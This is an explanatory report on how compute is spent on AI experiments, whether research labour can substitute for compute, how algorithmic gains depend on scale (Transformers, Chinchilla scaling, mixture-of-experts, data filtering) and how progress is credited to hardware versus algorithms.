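An AI laboratory usually tests an idea at a small scale before using it in a large training run. Researchers train one small model with the new method and another without it. If the new method does better, they repeat the comparison at several sizes, fit a scaling curve to each method and extend both curves to the size of the planned model. They need several sizes because some methods look much better at large scale than at small scale, and others look worse. The laboratory then combines the best ideas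 in one large run.

If a final training run will take 10^26 FLOP, testing 200 ideas with 10^21 FLOP each takes only 0.2% as much compute. Testing the best 20 at three sizes, 10^22, 10^23 and 10^24 FLOP, then takes 22% as much as the final run, and the largest size accounts for nine tenths of that. If researchers could trust the results from the two smaller sizes, this second round would use only about 2%.

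Renting an H100 cost $2.35 an hour in March 2026. At that price, and with the chip running at a third of its peak speed, an experiment that uses 10^21 FLOP costs about $2,000, and one that uses 10^24 FLOP costs about $2 million. If price-performance keeps growing 1.49-fold per year, the same experiments will cost a tenth as much in a little under six years.

Laboratories spend much of their money on experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, and that only about a tenth went to the final training runs of released models. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and unreleased models.

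The $5 billion comes from press reports of $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research. OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts, so Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. Most of the money for final runs went on GPT-4.5, which probably used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 an hour for each H100. At the top of all these ranges, the run would have cost about $1.2 billion, less than a quarter of the $5 billion.

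Two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, published comparable figures when they went public. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that final training runs made up 22.6% of R&D compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. Companies behind the frontier might need fewer experiments because they can learn from others what works. MiniMax fits this pattern but Z.ai does not, and the estimates are rough. Experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending, because chips often sit idle between experiments or after a failed job.

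The size of a model's final training run is a poor guide to the total compute used to develop it. GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, according to Epoch AI, but developing GPT-5 probably took more in total, because OpenAI's spending on research compute was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025.

### The compute behind individual innovations

The experiments that introduce a new method can require little computation. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used to develop Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models. Where the original papers gave enough detail, Barnett added up the operations in all their experiments and recorded the total speed of the hardware.

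The experiments in the paper that introduced the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP in total, on a single machine with eight Nvidia P100 chips. At peak speed, that machine would have needed more than five days. One H100 at a third of its peak speed could do the same work in about a day and a half, for less than $100 at March 2026 rental prices.

Nine of the 36 innovations took a negligible number of operations. Most new training methods need a full training run to show that they work. But some innovations only reorganise a calculation without changing its result, so a few training steps are enough to test them. These tests may still need many chips. Barnett's example is ZeRO, a method that saves memory by dividing the data structures used to train a model among many chips. Its developers used hardware with a combined speed of 5 × 10^16 operations per second, about 600 times the speed of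 the machine used for the Transformer.

Among the innovations that did need substantial compute, the amount needed grew 2.53-fold per year (95% confidence interval 1.86 to 3.38). Barnett estimates that price-performance grew about 1.3-fold per year over the period. On a logarithmic scale, cheaper computation accounts for a little over a quarter of the increase, close to its share of the growth in training compute. Most of the rest came from researchers spending more.

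Barnett also asked how many of the innovations researchers could have developed under strict compute limits. About half needed no more operations than training GPT-2, a small 2019 model, and about half needed no more hardware than eight H100s. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

That conclusion is stronger than the data support. Papers report successful experiments and leave out most of the failures. They also seldom include the later, larger trials that convinced developers to use a method in an expensive model. If a laboratory tests 50 ideas to find one that works, the published experiment may account for only a small part of the compute used to find it. Barnett also counted innovations without weighing their benefits, so the half that needed little compute may have brought more or less than half of the progress. But researchers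 with less compute would have used it more carefully, and some of the innovations that used a lot of compute might have been possible with less.

This helps explain why innovations can look cheap to develop even though laboratories spend billions on research compute. Inventing a method may take a few chips, but finding out which of many methods will work in a frontier model takes far more.

### Can researchers replace compute?

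Researchers can find better algorithms by running more experiments or by thinking harder about which ones to run. If AI systems start to do much of that thinking, research labour could grow very quickly while the number of chips grows slowly. How much faster algorithms would then improve depends on how well labour can replace compute.

Economists often describe such cases with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function:

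research effort = (γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is research compute, L is research labour, and γ is the weight of compute, between 0 and 1. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. When σ is exactly 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

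Suppose compute and labour have equal weight, compute stays fixed, and labour grows a thousandfold:

| σ | Research effort with 1,000× the labour | Limit with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266× | none |
| 1 | 32× | none |
| 0.83 | 10× | 32× |
| 0.7 | 4.5× | 5× |
| 0.5 | 2× | 2× |

When σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, so a shortage of one limits the value of the other. Even with an unlimited number of brilliant researchers, progress would be limited by how quickly they could run experiments.

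#### Two estimates that disagree

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. It compares each company's compute per employee with the price of labour relative to compute. This version gives an estimate of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

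But a trial that was informative in 2016 may say little about a model thousands of times as large. In a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced research compute with the number of experiments near the size of the largest models:

frontier experiments = x × research compute / training compute

Here x measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If trials a thousandth of the size of the final model are good enough, x is 1,000. The estimate of σ was now −0.10. The economic model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

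The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute as it got cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that they could substitute it for labour. If we count frontier-sized experiments instead, companies spent a growing share on them even as they got more expensive, as they would if they could not do without them.

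Neither number is reliable. The sample has only 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. The result of 2.58 fell to 1.49 with only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 with a different calculation of compute prices. The last figure would make compute and labour weak complements.

The second version has a more basic problem. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly data on research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes one of the two inputs, the number of frontier experiments, the same for every company in every year, and they warn that the estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

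### Whether AI researchers could get round the limit

The disagreement matters most for the idea of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems find better algorithms, those algorithms make the systems better researchers, and progress keeps accelerating without new hardware. Hanson's explanation makes this unlikely, because algorithms could not improve much without the hardware needed to find them. Whitfill and Wu reach a similar result if σ is below 1. Progress could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as algorithms improved, which they consider implausible.

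Tom Davidson, a researcher who studies the effects of advanced AI, disputes this in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Sceptics often borrow σ from other industries. An estimate for American manufacturing is about 0.7, and with that value the formula implies that unlimited AI labour would speed up research only about fivefold. Davidson objects that such estimates come from small changes in the ratio of labour to capital, often by a factor of about two, so they are weak evidence about a thousandfold increase. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And they tend to be higher over longer periods, because companies find new ways to work with the inputs they have.

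Davidson's most important point is that a laboratory can get more from its experiments on the same chips. When algorithms become twice as efficient, it can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. AI researchers could also design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, this last improvement would raise x, which they treat as fixed.

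Davidson argues that experiments near the size of the largest models cannot have been the main limit on algorithmic progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer of these experiments, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck, in which only these experiments count and their number stays the same if the supply of chips does not change. It is less conclusive against a milder version, since the number of researchers grew rapidly over the same period and may have made up for the smaller number of experiments.

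Davidson guesses that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. The guess is based partly on a judgement, informed by conversations with AI researchers, that unlimited AI labour could speed up progress at least tenfold and probably more than thirtyfold. Davidson expects compute to matter little until labour has grown by several orders of magnitude. But the table shows a considerable difference before then. A thousandfold increase in labour multiplies research effort by 32 if σ is 1 and by only 10 if it is 0.83.

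The limits also depend on the weight of compute, which Davidson sets at a half. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models. Giving compute a weight of the remaining two thirds would lower the limit for σ = 0.83 from 32× to less than 8×.

#### Evidence from 2026

AI systems now do a substantial amount of research work. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers ran a record number of experiments per person in August 2026. They had been using coding agents more, but they also had more compute, so the record does not show how much each contributed.

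AI labour runs on chips, so cheaper hardware can increase both inputs in the CES formula at once. Cunningham and colleagues quote OpenAI's statement from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months.

In some tests, AI agents ran out of good ideas before they ran out of resources. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes giving agents six days, computing resources and thousands of dollars of credit to answer the questions behind two unpublished AI papers. The papers' authors rejected both results. The agents had dropped promising directions because of poor data and left more than half of their credit for using AI models unspent. These cases illustrate that judgement can be the limit instead of compute, but two cases are too few to show how often it is.

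Cunningham and colleagues also roughly calculated whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with a fixed amount of training compute. They estimated that, for this to happen, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, would have to raise research productivity by about 15%. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, after a gain of 16 points in a little over a year, or about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues think even this is too high, though they expect the gain per point to be rising. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, urges caution with such self-reports.

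METR later estimated that Anthropic's AI was advancing about twice as fast as before, but Anthropic removed the bottleneck analysis from the published report, as Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Better evidence would have to come from inside the laboratories. Cunningham and colleagues propose giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental compute, using AI labour instead of people to make the experiment cheaper. An even cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

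In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the median researcher would have given up 30% of the team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months. When a separate question asked about giving up headcount instead, the median answer was 40%. If both losses would hurt equally and σ is 1, compute has a weight of about 0.59. We can't estimate σ from these answers, because that requires knowing how the trade changes as compute becomes scarcer.

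## Algorithms whose advantage grows with compute

AI labs test new methods in training runs of several sizes because a method's advantage over older ones can change with scale. If the advantage grows, the same code saves more computation in a large run than in a small one. Cheaper hardware then adds to apparent algorithmic progress by making larger runs affordable, even if no one invents a new method.

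### The gain as a function of compute

The compute-equivalent gain can be written as a function, f(C), where C is the compute the old method uses. The new method reaches the same loss with C / f(C). Suppose both methods follow scaling laws with the same floor. The gap above the floor is a × C^(−α) for the old method and b × C^(−β) for the new one. The losses are equal when

a × C^(−α) = b × (C / f(C))^(−β)

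and solving for the gain gives

f(C) = (a/b)^(1/β) × C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, C cancels and the gain is the same at every scale. If β is larger than α, loss falls faster with the new method and the gain grows with C.

Take α/β = 0.8. The gain then grows as C^0.2, so each tenfold rise in compute multiplies it by 10^0.2, or about 1.6, with no new invention. For a method that starts with a gain of 5:

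| Compute used by the old method | Gain |
|---|---|
| 10^18 FLOP | 5× |
| 10^20 FLOP | 13× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 32× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 79× |

A method can also be worse at small scale than the one it will later replace. With the same exponents, a method that breaks even at 10^20 FLOP needs 2.5 times as much compute as the old one at 10^18, but only 40% as much at 10^22. Researchers who could run only the small trial would reject it.

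We can also fix the new method's compute and calculate how much more the old one would need to reach the same loss. The gain then grows as C^(β/α − 1), or about 1.8-fold for each tenfold rise in compute in this example. The two versions give the same gain at any given loss but different gains for the same number of operations, and the difference becomes large in long extrapolations.

### Many small improvements

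How much past progress came from algorithms like this? By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made training language models 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find the individual improvements behind that number.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. Starting from a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, they put back older components and measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. (They use natural logarithms, so a model with this loss is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 200 equally likely tokens.)

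| Modern component | Gain over the older one |
|---|---|
| Schedule for changing the size of training steps | under 1.05× |
| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | 1.17× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | 1.44× |
| AdamW, a method for turning gradients into parameter changes | 1.67× |
| Rescaling numbers before each layer's calculation, not after | 1.87× |

The combined gains were also smaller than the product of the separate gains. The team built a "Retro" Transformer with four of the older components. If the separate gains had multiplied, the modern version would have been 3.55 times as efficient as the Retro one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole change from an LSTM to a modern Transformer, the product was 21.7×, while the measured gain was 7.9×.

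Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting the engine of a Ford Model T into a modern car. The old engine would probably perform worse there than in its original car because the other parts do not suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much better the new engine is. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, though, because the 1.33× figure comes from curves fitted to many runs, while comparing individual runs gives 2.7×.

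Adding other papers' estimates for mixture-of-experts models, better data and better tokenizers (the programs that cut text into tokens) raises the total from 7.9× to about 76×. At small scale, the known improvements therefore fall short of 22,000× by a factor of almost 300.

### Transformers against LSTMs

The team then trained both architectures at a range of sizes on the same web text, with Transformers up to 29 million parameters and LSTMs up to 20.5 million. Loss above the irreducible floor fell with compute C as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer and as C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The ratio of the exponents is 0.72, so the Transformer's gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM almost doubles with every tenfold rise in the LSTM's compute.

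The Transformer's measured gain in compute efficiency over the LSTM was 7.9× at a loss of 5.3 and 29× at a loss of 4.4. According to the fitted curves, lowering the loss from 5.3 to 4.4 took about 100 times as much compute with an LSTM, but only about 27 times as much with a Transformer. Extrapolated to the compute that developers typically used in 2017, when the Transformer appeared, the gain is about 77×. Two earlier estimates for similar scales were 60× and 20 to 50×.

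The Retro Transformer had an exponent of 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's 0.093. AdamW's advantage over SGD, the older method, also stayed roughly constant as compute increased. The gain therefore grew mostly because of the original switch to Transformers rather than later refinements.

### Dividing compute between the model and its text

The training compute of a Transformer is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget must choose between a larger model and more text. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in compute on a larger model. In 2022 researchers at DeepMind found that parameters and text should grow at about the same rate, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this. Later studies traced Kaplan's error to small test models, the omission of some parameters from the count, and an unsuitable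 setting for the start of training.

By the formulas that Gundlach and colleagues use, a developer with 10^24 FLOP who followed Kaplan would train a model with 1.2 trillion parameters on 140 billion tokens. A developer who followed the Chinchilla rule would train one with 41 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens. The resulting gain depends on scale, but not as a simple power of compute:

| Training compute | Gain from the Chinchilla rule |
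|---|---|
| 10^16 FLOP | 2.6× |
| 10^19 FLOP | 1.0× |
| 10^22 FLOP | 3.4× |
| 10^24 FLOP | 18× |

Around 10^19 FLOP, the two rules lead to almost the same model, so a trial at that size could not have revealed the mistake. With more compute, Kaplan's rule leaves models increasingly short of training text. The calculation assumes that developers followed Kaplan's rule before 2022, but for many models nobody outside the company knows which rule they followed.

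### Rebuilding a decade of progress

With these pieces, the team extrapolated the total gain over LSTMs to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, their figure for a typical notable model in 2023:

| Change | Gain | Share of the total (logarithmic) |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer, scaled by Kaplan's rule | 352× | 72% |
| Kaplan's rule to the Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| Mixture-of-experts and the smaller changes | 2.6× | 12% |
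| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of the total. The remaining difference from 22,000× is a factor of 6.5, which the team suggests could come from better data, tokenizers, many small innovations or errors in the exponents. At 10^16 FLOP, the same changes might be worth only about 20×. A university group training tiny models has therefore gained far less from a decade of algorithmic progress than a large company has.

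The 3,360× gain depends on which model's compute we hold fixed. Using the paper's rounded fits, an LSTM would need about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP to match a Retro Transformer trained with 1.3 × 10^22, a gain of about 1,400×, which is close to the product of the first two rows. But if the LSTM is trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, a Retro Transformer could match it with 5.6 × 10^19, a gain of about 230×.

### Progress compared with what?

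Imagine that a laboratory adopts a mixture-of-experts Transformer and then trains a larger version every year without changing the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that its compute-equivalent gain over LSTMs would grow by about 63% per year. If they instead take ordinary "dense" Transformers, which use all their parameters for every token, as the reference algorithm, the gain stays at 2× and the growth rate is zero. (They assume that mixture-of-experts models have the same advantage at every scale.)

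Each new model would have been harder to match with an LSTM than the last, so in that sense the growth is real. But nobody was going to train an LSTM, and the laboratory has discovered nothing since the first year. A high measured rate of progress against an old method therefore does not guarantee improvement on current models.

Part of this apparent progress comes directly from hardware. Chips' performance per dollar has recently grown by a factor of 1.49 per year. If the laboratory's compute grew only for that reason, with its budget and everything else fixed, the fitted exponents imply that the Transformer's gain over the LSTM would still grow by about 17% per year.

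### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest Transformer in these experiments took roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP to train, so the 2023 figure extrapolates over almost five orders of magnitude. Over that range, small errors in the exponents greatly change the total. If the true difference between the two exponents is 25% larger or smaller than measured, and the curves are set to match the measured losses at 10^16 FLOP, the total could be anywhere from 485× to 35,860×. The ICML abstract by Gundlach and colleagues still gives an earlier total of 6,930×, about twice the current one.

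The conclusion that most of the gain depends on scale is more robust than the estimate of the total gain, and it held in every variation the team tried. But those variations all start from the measured difference between LSTMs and Transformers. The LSTMs may have been at a disadvantage, because researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time learning how to scale LSTMs.

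The settings can make a large difference. The standard LSTM recipe included dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Removing it lowered a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. The team removed it and confirmed that two-layer LSTMs did worse than one-layer ones. But they trained the LSTMs to use information from only the last 32 tokens, while the Transformers could use up to 128. This may have held back the larger LSTMs in particular.

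The result also applies only to the plain LSTM, which was available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that a redesigned version reaches a lower loss than Transformers for the same training compute, and that its advantage grows with the length of the text. Recurrent networks therefore do not necessarily fall behind as compute grows.

#### Better data

All the models in these experiments learned from the same text, so the gains do not include any from better training data. The team cites efficiency differences of up to about 3× between historical web datasets, although the makers of one newer dataset claim 10×.

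Better data may matter more than better model designs. *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, by Patel and Han (2026), compares the model designs and datasets of 2019 with those of about 2025. The older dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newer ones draw on the whole web and use a trained classifier to select text that improves models. On one reading, better data brought most of the progress of those years and changes to the model brought much less, though Patel and Han call this reading naive. Epoch AI also thinks that better data may account for most of what people call algorithmic progress.

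Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, reviews the evidence in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026). Relying heavily on Gundlach's results, he concludes that the Transformer made a huge difference, but that other changes to the core learning algorithm have added perhaps a 10× improvement since 2018, or about 30% per year. He counts other kinds of improvement separately, including better data, methods for handling long texts, and code tuned to particular chips.

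As a check, Byrnes looked at nanochat, a small language model by Andrej Karpathy. It matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019. Byrnes suggests that the 600-fold drop in cost might break down like this:

| Source of the saving | Factor |
|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× |
| Code better suited to the chips | 2.5× |
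| Better data | 8× |

Only the total saving is measured, and Byrnes, who has never trained a language model, presents its breakdown into factors as a plausible guess. On a logarithmic scale, hardware would account for 28% of the saving and data for a third. Both models are Transformers of similar ability, so the comparison leaves out Transformers' growing advantage over LSTMs. Costs still halved about every nine months.

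Byrnes also warns about counting the same gain twice. If a new chip supports a shorter number format and engineers find a way to train with it, a company may call the saving algorithmic progress, even though an outsider who measures operations per dollar has already counted it as hardware progress.

### Mixture-of-experts models

Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant gain of 2× for mixture-of-experts models. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) argues that this understates the role of scale, because other studies found larger gains that grow with compute.

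The advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute when developers choose the best amount of training text for each model. In *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (2024), Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues estimate that a dense model needs 20 times as much compute to match a mixture-of-experts model trained with 10^20 FLOP, and more than 40 times as much above 10^25. The second figure is an extrapolation far beyond their experiments. In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues had predicted that dense models would overtake mixture-of-experts models at very large sizes, but they had trained all their models on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues explain that mixture-of-experts models need longer training to do well, so they eventually fall behind if the model grows while the amount of text stays fixed.

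Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained over 300 models and also found a gain that grows as a power of compute. Their fitted formula implies that the gain grows by about a quarter each time compute increases tenfold, much more slowly than the gain of Transformers over LSTMs. The formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. They tested this by training two models on the same trillion tokens, one that uses 0.85 billion of its 17.5 billion parameters for each token and a dense one with 6.1 billion parameters. The first model reached a slightly lower loss with about a seventh of the compute. This confirms the size of the gain near one scale, but the evidence that the gain grows comes from the smaller runs.

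The two teams' estimates of the gain at 10^20 FLOP differ by a factor of about four. Changing only the 2× in Gundlach's reconstruction to 7× would raise the total from 3,360× to almost 12,000×.

More compute is not enough to obtain these gains, because the additional experts take up memory. Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues (2025), in *Joint MoE Scaling Laws*, used results from more than 280 training runs to calculate the best number of experts when the model and its key-value cache have to fit in a given amount of memory:

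| Compute budget | 24 GB | 80 GB (one H100) | 640 GB (eight H100s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 FLOP | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
| 10^22 FLOP | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 FLOP | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1 | 1 | 16 |

A mixture-of-experts model with only one expert is an ordinary dense model. Ludziejewski and colleagues find that the savings from extra experts grow with compute when memory is unlimited, but that the best number of experts falls as the compute budget grows when memory is limited. A developer with plenty of compute wants to use more parameters for each token, and if memory limits the total, this leaves less room for parameters that are idle most of the time. Mixture-of-experts models therefore gain the most when memory grows along with compute.

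### Advantages that shrink

Some improvements help small models most. Developers usually filter web text before training and throw most of it away. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) tested whether this still helps when compute is plentiful. The researchers took 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, and made five filtered versions, the strictest keeping 2.1% of the text. They trained models of different sizes on each version for increasingly long runs, repeating the text as needed.

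A model with 15 million parameters did better when trained on most of the filtered versions than on the unfiltered text, however long training lasted. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered versions. Filters remove useful information along with the rubbish, and a model that trains for long enough learns all it can from what is left. Large models even benefited from extra pages with their words randomly shuffled, because related words such as "France" and "Paris" still tend to appear on the same page.

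Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for all of Common Crawl, training on unfiltered text would overtake training on text passed through one common set of filters at about 10^30 FLOP. This is roughly 2,000 times the compute used to train Grok 4, so filtering is still useful today. The estimate extrapolates from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to 240 trillion and covers only dense models.

How strictly to filter training text depends on compute relative to the supply of text. Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, found the same pattern in models trained on captioned images. With little compute, keeping only the top 10 to 20% of the data worked best, but with more compute, looser filters did better because models learn less from good examples each time they are repeated. If the supply of good text grew as fast as compute, strict filters could keep their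 advantage.

Optimizers, the methods that turn gradients into parameter changes, are a second case. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten of them after careful tuning. The fastest were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 100 million parameters, but only 1.1 times as fast for models with 1.2 billion. Developers had claimed speed-ups of up to 2×, partly because they compared their methods with a poorly tuned AdamW.

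### Does scale make algorithms easier to find?

Forethought argues that compute helps people discover scale-dependent algorithms as well as use them. A new method has to beat an old one that researchers have tuned for years. A clumsy first attempt may hide a 1.2× advantage, but an implementation that wastes nine tenths of a 1,000× advantage is still 100 times as good as the old method. On this view, if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, researchers would find it hard to miss. Larger experiments therefore reduce how much judgement researchers need, which is a different benefit from running more experiments.

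The argument starts from an estimate of how much past progress depended on growing compute. Using figures from the first version of Gundlach's paper, Forethought compares a gain of 21,400× between 2017 and 2025 with a gain of 155× if compute had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, about half of the progress would have disappeared without the growth in compute. The totals have since changed, but the argument depends only on a large difference between the two gains.

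The advantage of the Chinchilla rule grows with compute. It was negligible around 10^19 FLOP, and Byrnes points out that researchers found the rule fairly soon after training runs became large enough for it to matter. Cost may also have affected the timing, because finding the error that the rule corrected required many large training runs.

The Transformer is weaker evidence because discovering it did not take an enormous computer. Its inventors needed only about 4 × 10^19 FLOP for all their experiments, by Barnett's count, and its advantage over LSTMs was already large at that scale. That visible advantage may have helped other researchers adopt it quickly.

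It is also unclear how far the argument applies to newer methods. Forethought expects reinforcement learning for reasoning models to depend on scale, because a model has to solve some problems by itself before training can reward it, and small models improve less. But nobody has measured how the gain from this method changes with compute, and developers apply it after so many other training steps that its effect would be hard to isolate.

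Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the most extreme kind of scale dependence with a simple formula:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing until compute grows.

They also offer another explanation for Gundlach's findings. Researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected compute to keep growing. They had little reason to look for methods that make the most of a small training run, and methods that need far more compute than anyone has are hard to test. If so, known algorithms are a biased sample of possible algorithms, and researchers with a fixed supply of chips might find a different set. Academic groups with small budgets already do some of this work.

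## Measuring the shares of hardware and algorithms

The best way to find out how much of an improvement came from hardware and how much from algorithms is to run both the old and the new program on both the old and the new machine. AI researchers rarely get all four results, because old chips are hard to find and would take far too long to train a modern model. They usually measure one or two and estimate the others.

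### How the order changes the credit

Even with all four results, the credit can be hard to divide. Take methods A and B from the example with a one-second limit, where B pays off only on the faster machine. In one second, they can process this many items:

| | Old machine | New machine |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| Method B | 140 | 62,700 |

Moving from algorithm A on the old machine to algorithm B on the new one multiplies the number of items by 63. If we change the machine first, we attribute a 32-fold gain to hardware and a twofold gain to the algorithm. If we change the algorithm first, it appears to do harm, cutting the number of items to 0.14 of what it was, and we then attribute a gain of about 450-fold to hardware.

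The answers differ because of interaction, the part of the joint gain that neither change would have produced alone. The separate effects, 32× and 0.14×, multiply to 4.4×, but the actual gain is 14 times as large as that.

A common way to divide the credit is the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing the gains from cooperation. It averages each input's contribution over every possible order. Gains here multiply, so we average their logarithms, which is the same as taking a geometric mean:

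hardware = √(31.6 × 448) ≈ 119×

algorithm = √(1.98 × 0.14) ≈ 0.53×

The two results multiply to 63, as they should. B is useful only because the machine is fast, and B makes the fast machine more useful. The Shapley value splits this interaction evenly, but nothing about the machines or the methods makes an even split the right one.

The result also depends on the units. If we average the number of items gained instead of the logarithms, hardware contributes about 46,600 items and the algorithm 15,100, so the algorithm gets a quarter of the credit instead of appearing harmful. If we measure the time for a fixed job of 62,700 items, the interaction disappears, because B is about four times as fast as A on either machine. For a job of 140 items, though, B takes 51 times as many operations as A.

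In practice, nobody would have used B on the old machine. If programmers can always choose the better method, inventing B makes no difference on the old machine and gives a factor of two on the new one. The geometric means are then 45× for hardware and 1.4× for the algorithm.

We can more easily say what we would lose without each input. Without the new machine, programmers would be back to 1,000 items, and without B they would be limited to 31,600. But the two losses add up to about 150% of the total gain, so they are not shares of it.

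### Experiments that AI Impacts proposed

AI Impacts describes the trade-off with indifference curves, an idea from economics. Each curve joins the combinations of hardware and software that perform equally well. In our example, A on a machine that performs 10^9 operations per second and B on one that performs 4.7 × 10^8 lie on the same curve, because either combination can process 31,600 items in a second.

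The group thought this picture plausible but listed ways it could fail. Performance might depend on the particular kind of hardware or on the training data, for example, so that no single "level" of hardware or software would predict it. The agenda proposed several ways to find out, with very rough guesses of the hours of work needed and the value of each project out of 10:

| Project | Hours | Value |
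|---|---|---|
| Solve a 1980s problem with modern methods on 1980s hardware | 2,000 | 9 |
| Attempt today's tasks with 1970s or 1980s methods on modern hardware | 2,000 | 8 |
| Estimate the effect of small changes from existing records | 100 | 8 |
| Find natural experiments, such as modern programs on small machines | 80 | 7 |
| Ask AI researchers what drove the progress they saw | 20 | 7 |

A modern researcher who tries to use only old methods may find it hard to ignore what people have learned since. AI Impacts suggested recruiting students whose education was "incomplete in the right ways."

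In 2022 Andrej Karpathy tried something close to the first project. He rebuilt a 1989 network that read handwritten digits, keeping its original size but training it with modern techniques. Its error rate fell by 60%, as Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues recount in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). The experiment did not hold the hardware fixed, because Karpathy used a modern computer.

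Estimates from small changes are much easier to make, but AI Impacts warned that they become less reliable over larger changes. For example, measuring how much one algorithm speeds up on slightly faster machines would not show that another eventually overtakes it.

### Six fields in 2013

In 2013 Katja Grace, a founder of AI Impacts, estimated how much hardware and algorithms had each contributed to progress in six fields: chess, Go, factoring large numbers, machine learning and two kinds of problem-solving software. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* (2017) reports her finding that gains from algorithms were roughly 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware, so algorithms accounted for roughly a third to a half of the total.

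For chess and Go, Grace used published tests to estimate how much a program improves when its hardware doubles in speed. According to Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), she then subtracted the improvement expected from Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors per chip, and attributed the rest to software. This method counts any interaction between hardware and software as software progress, including the extra gain when a new program benefits more from a faster machine than the old one did.

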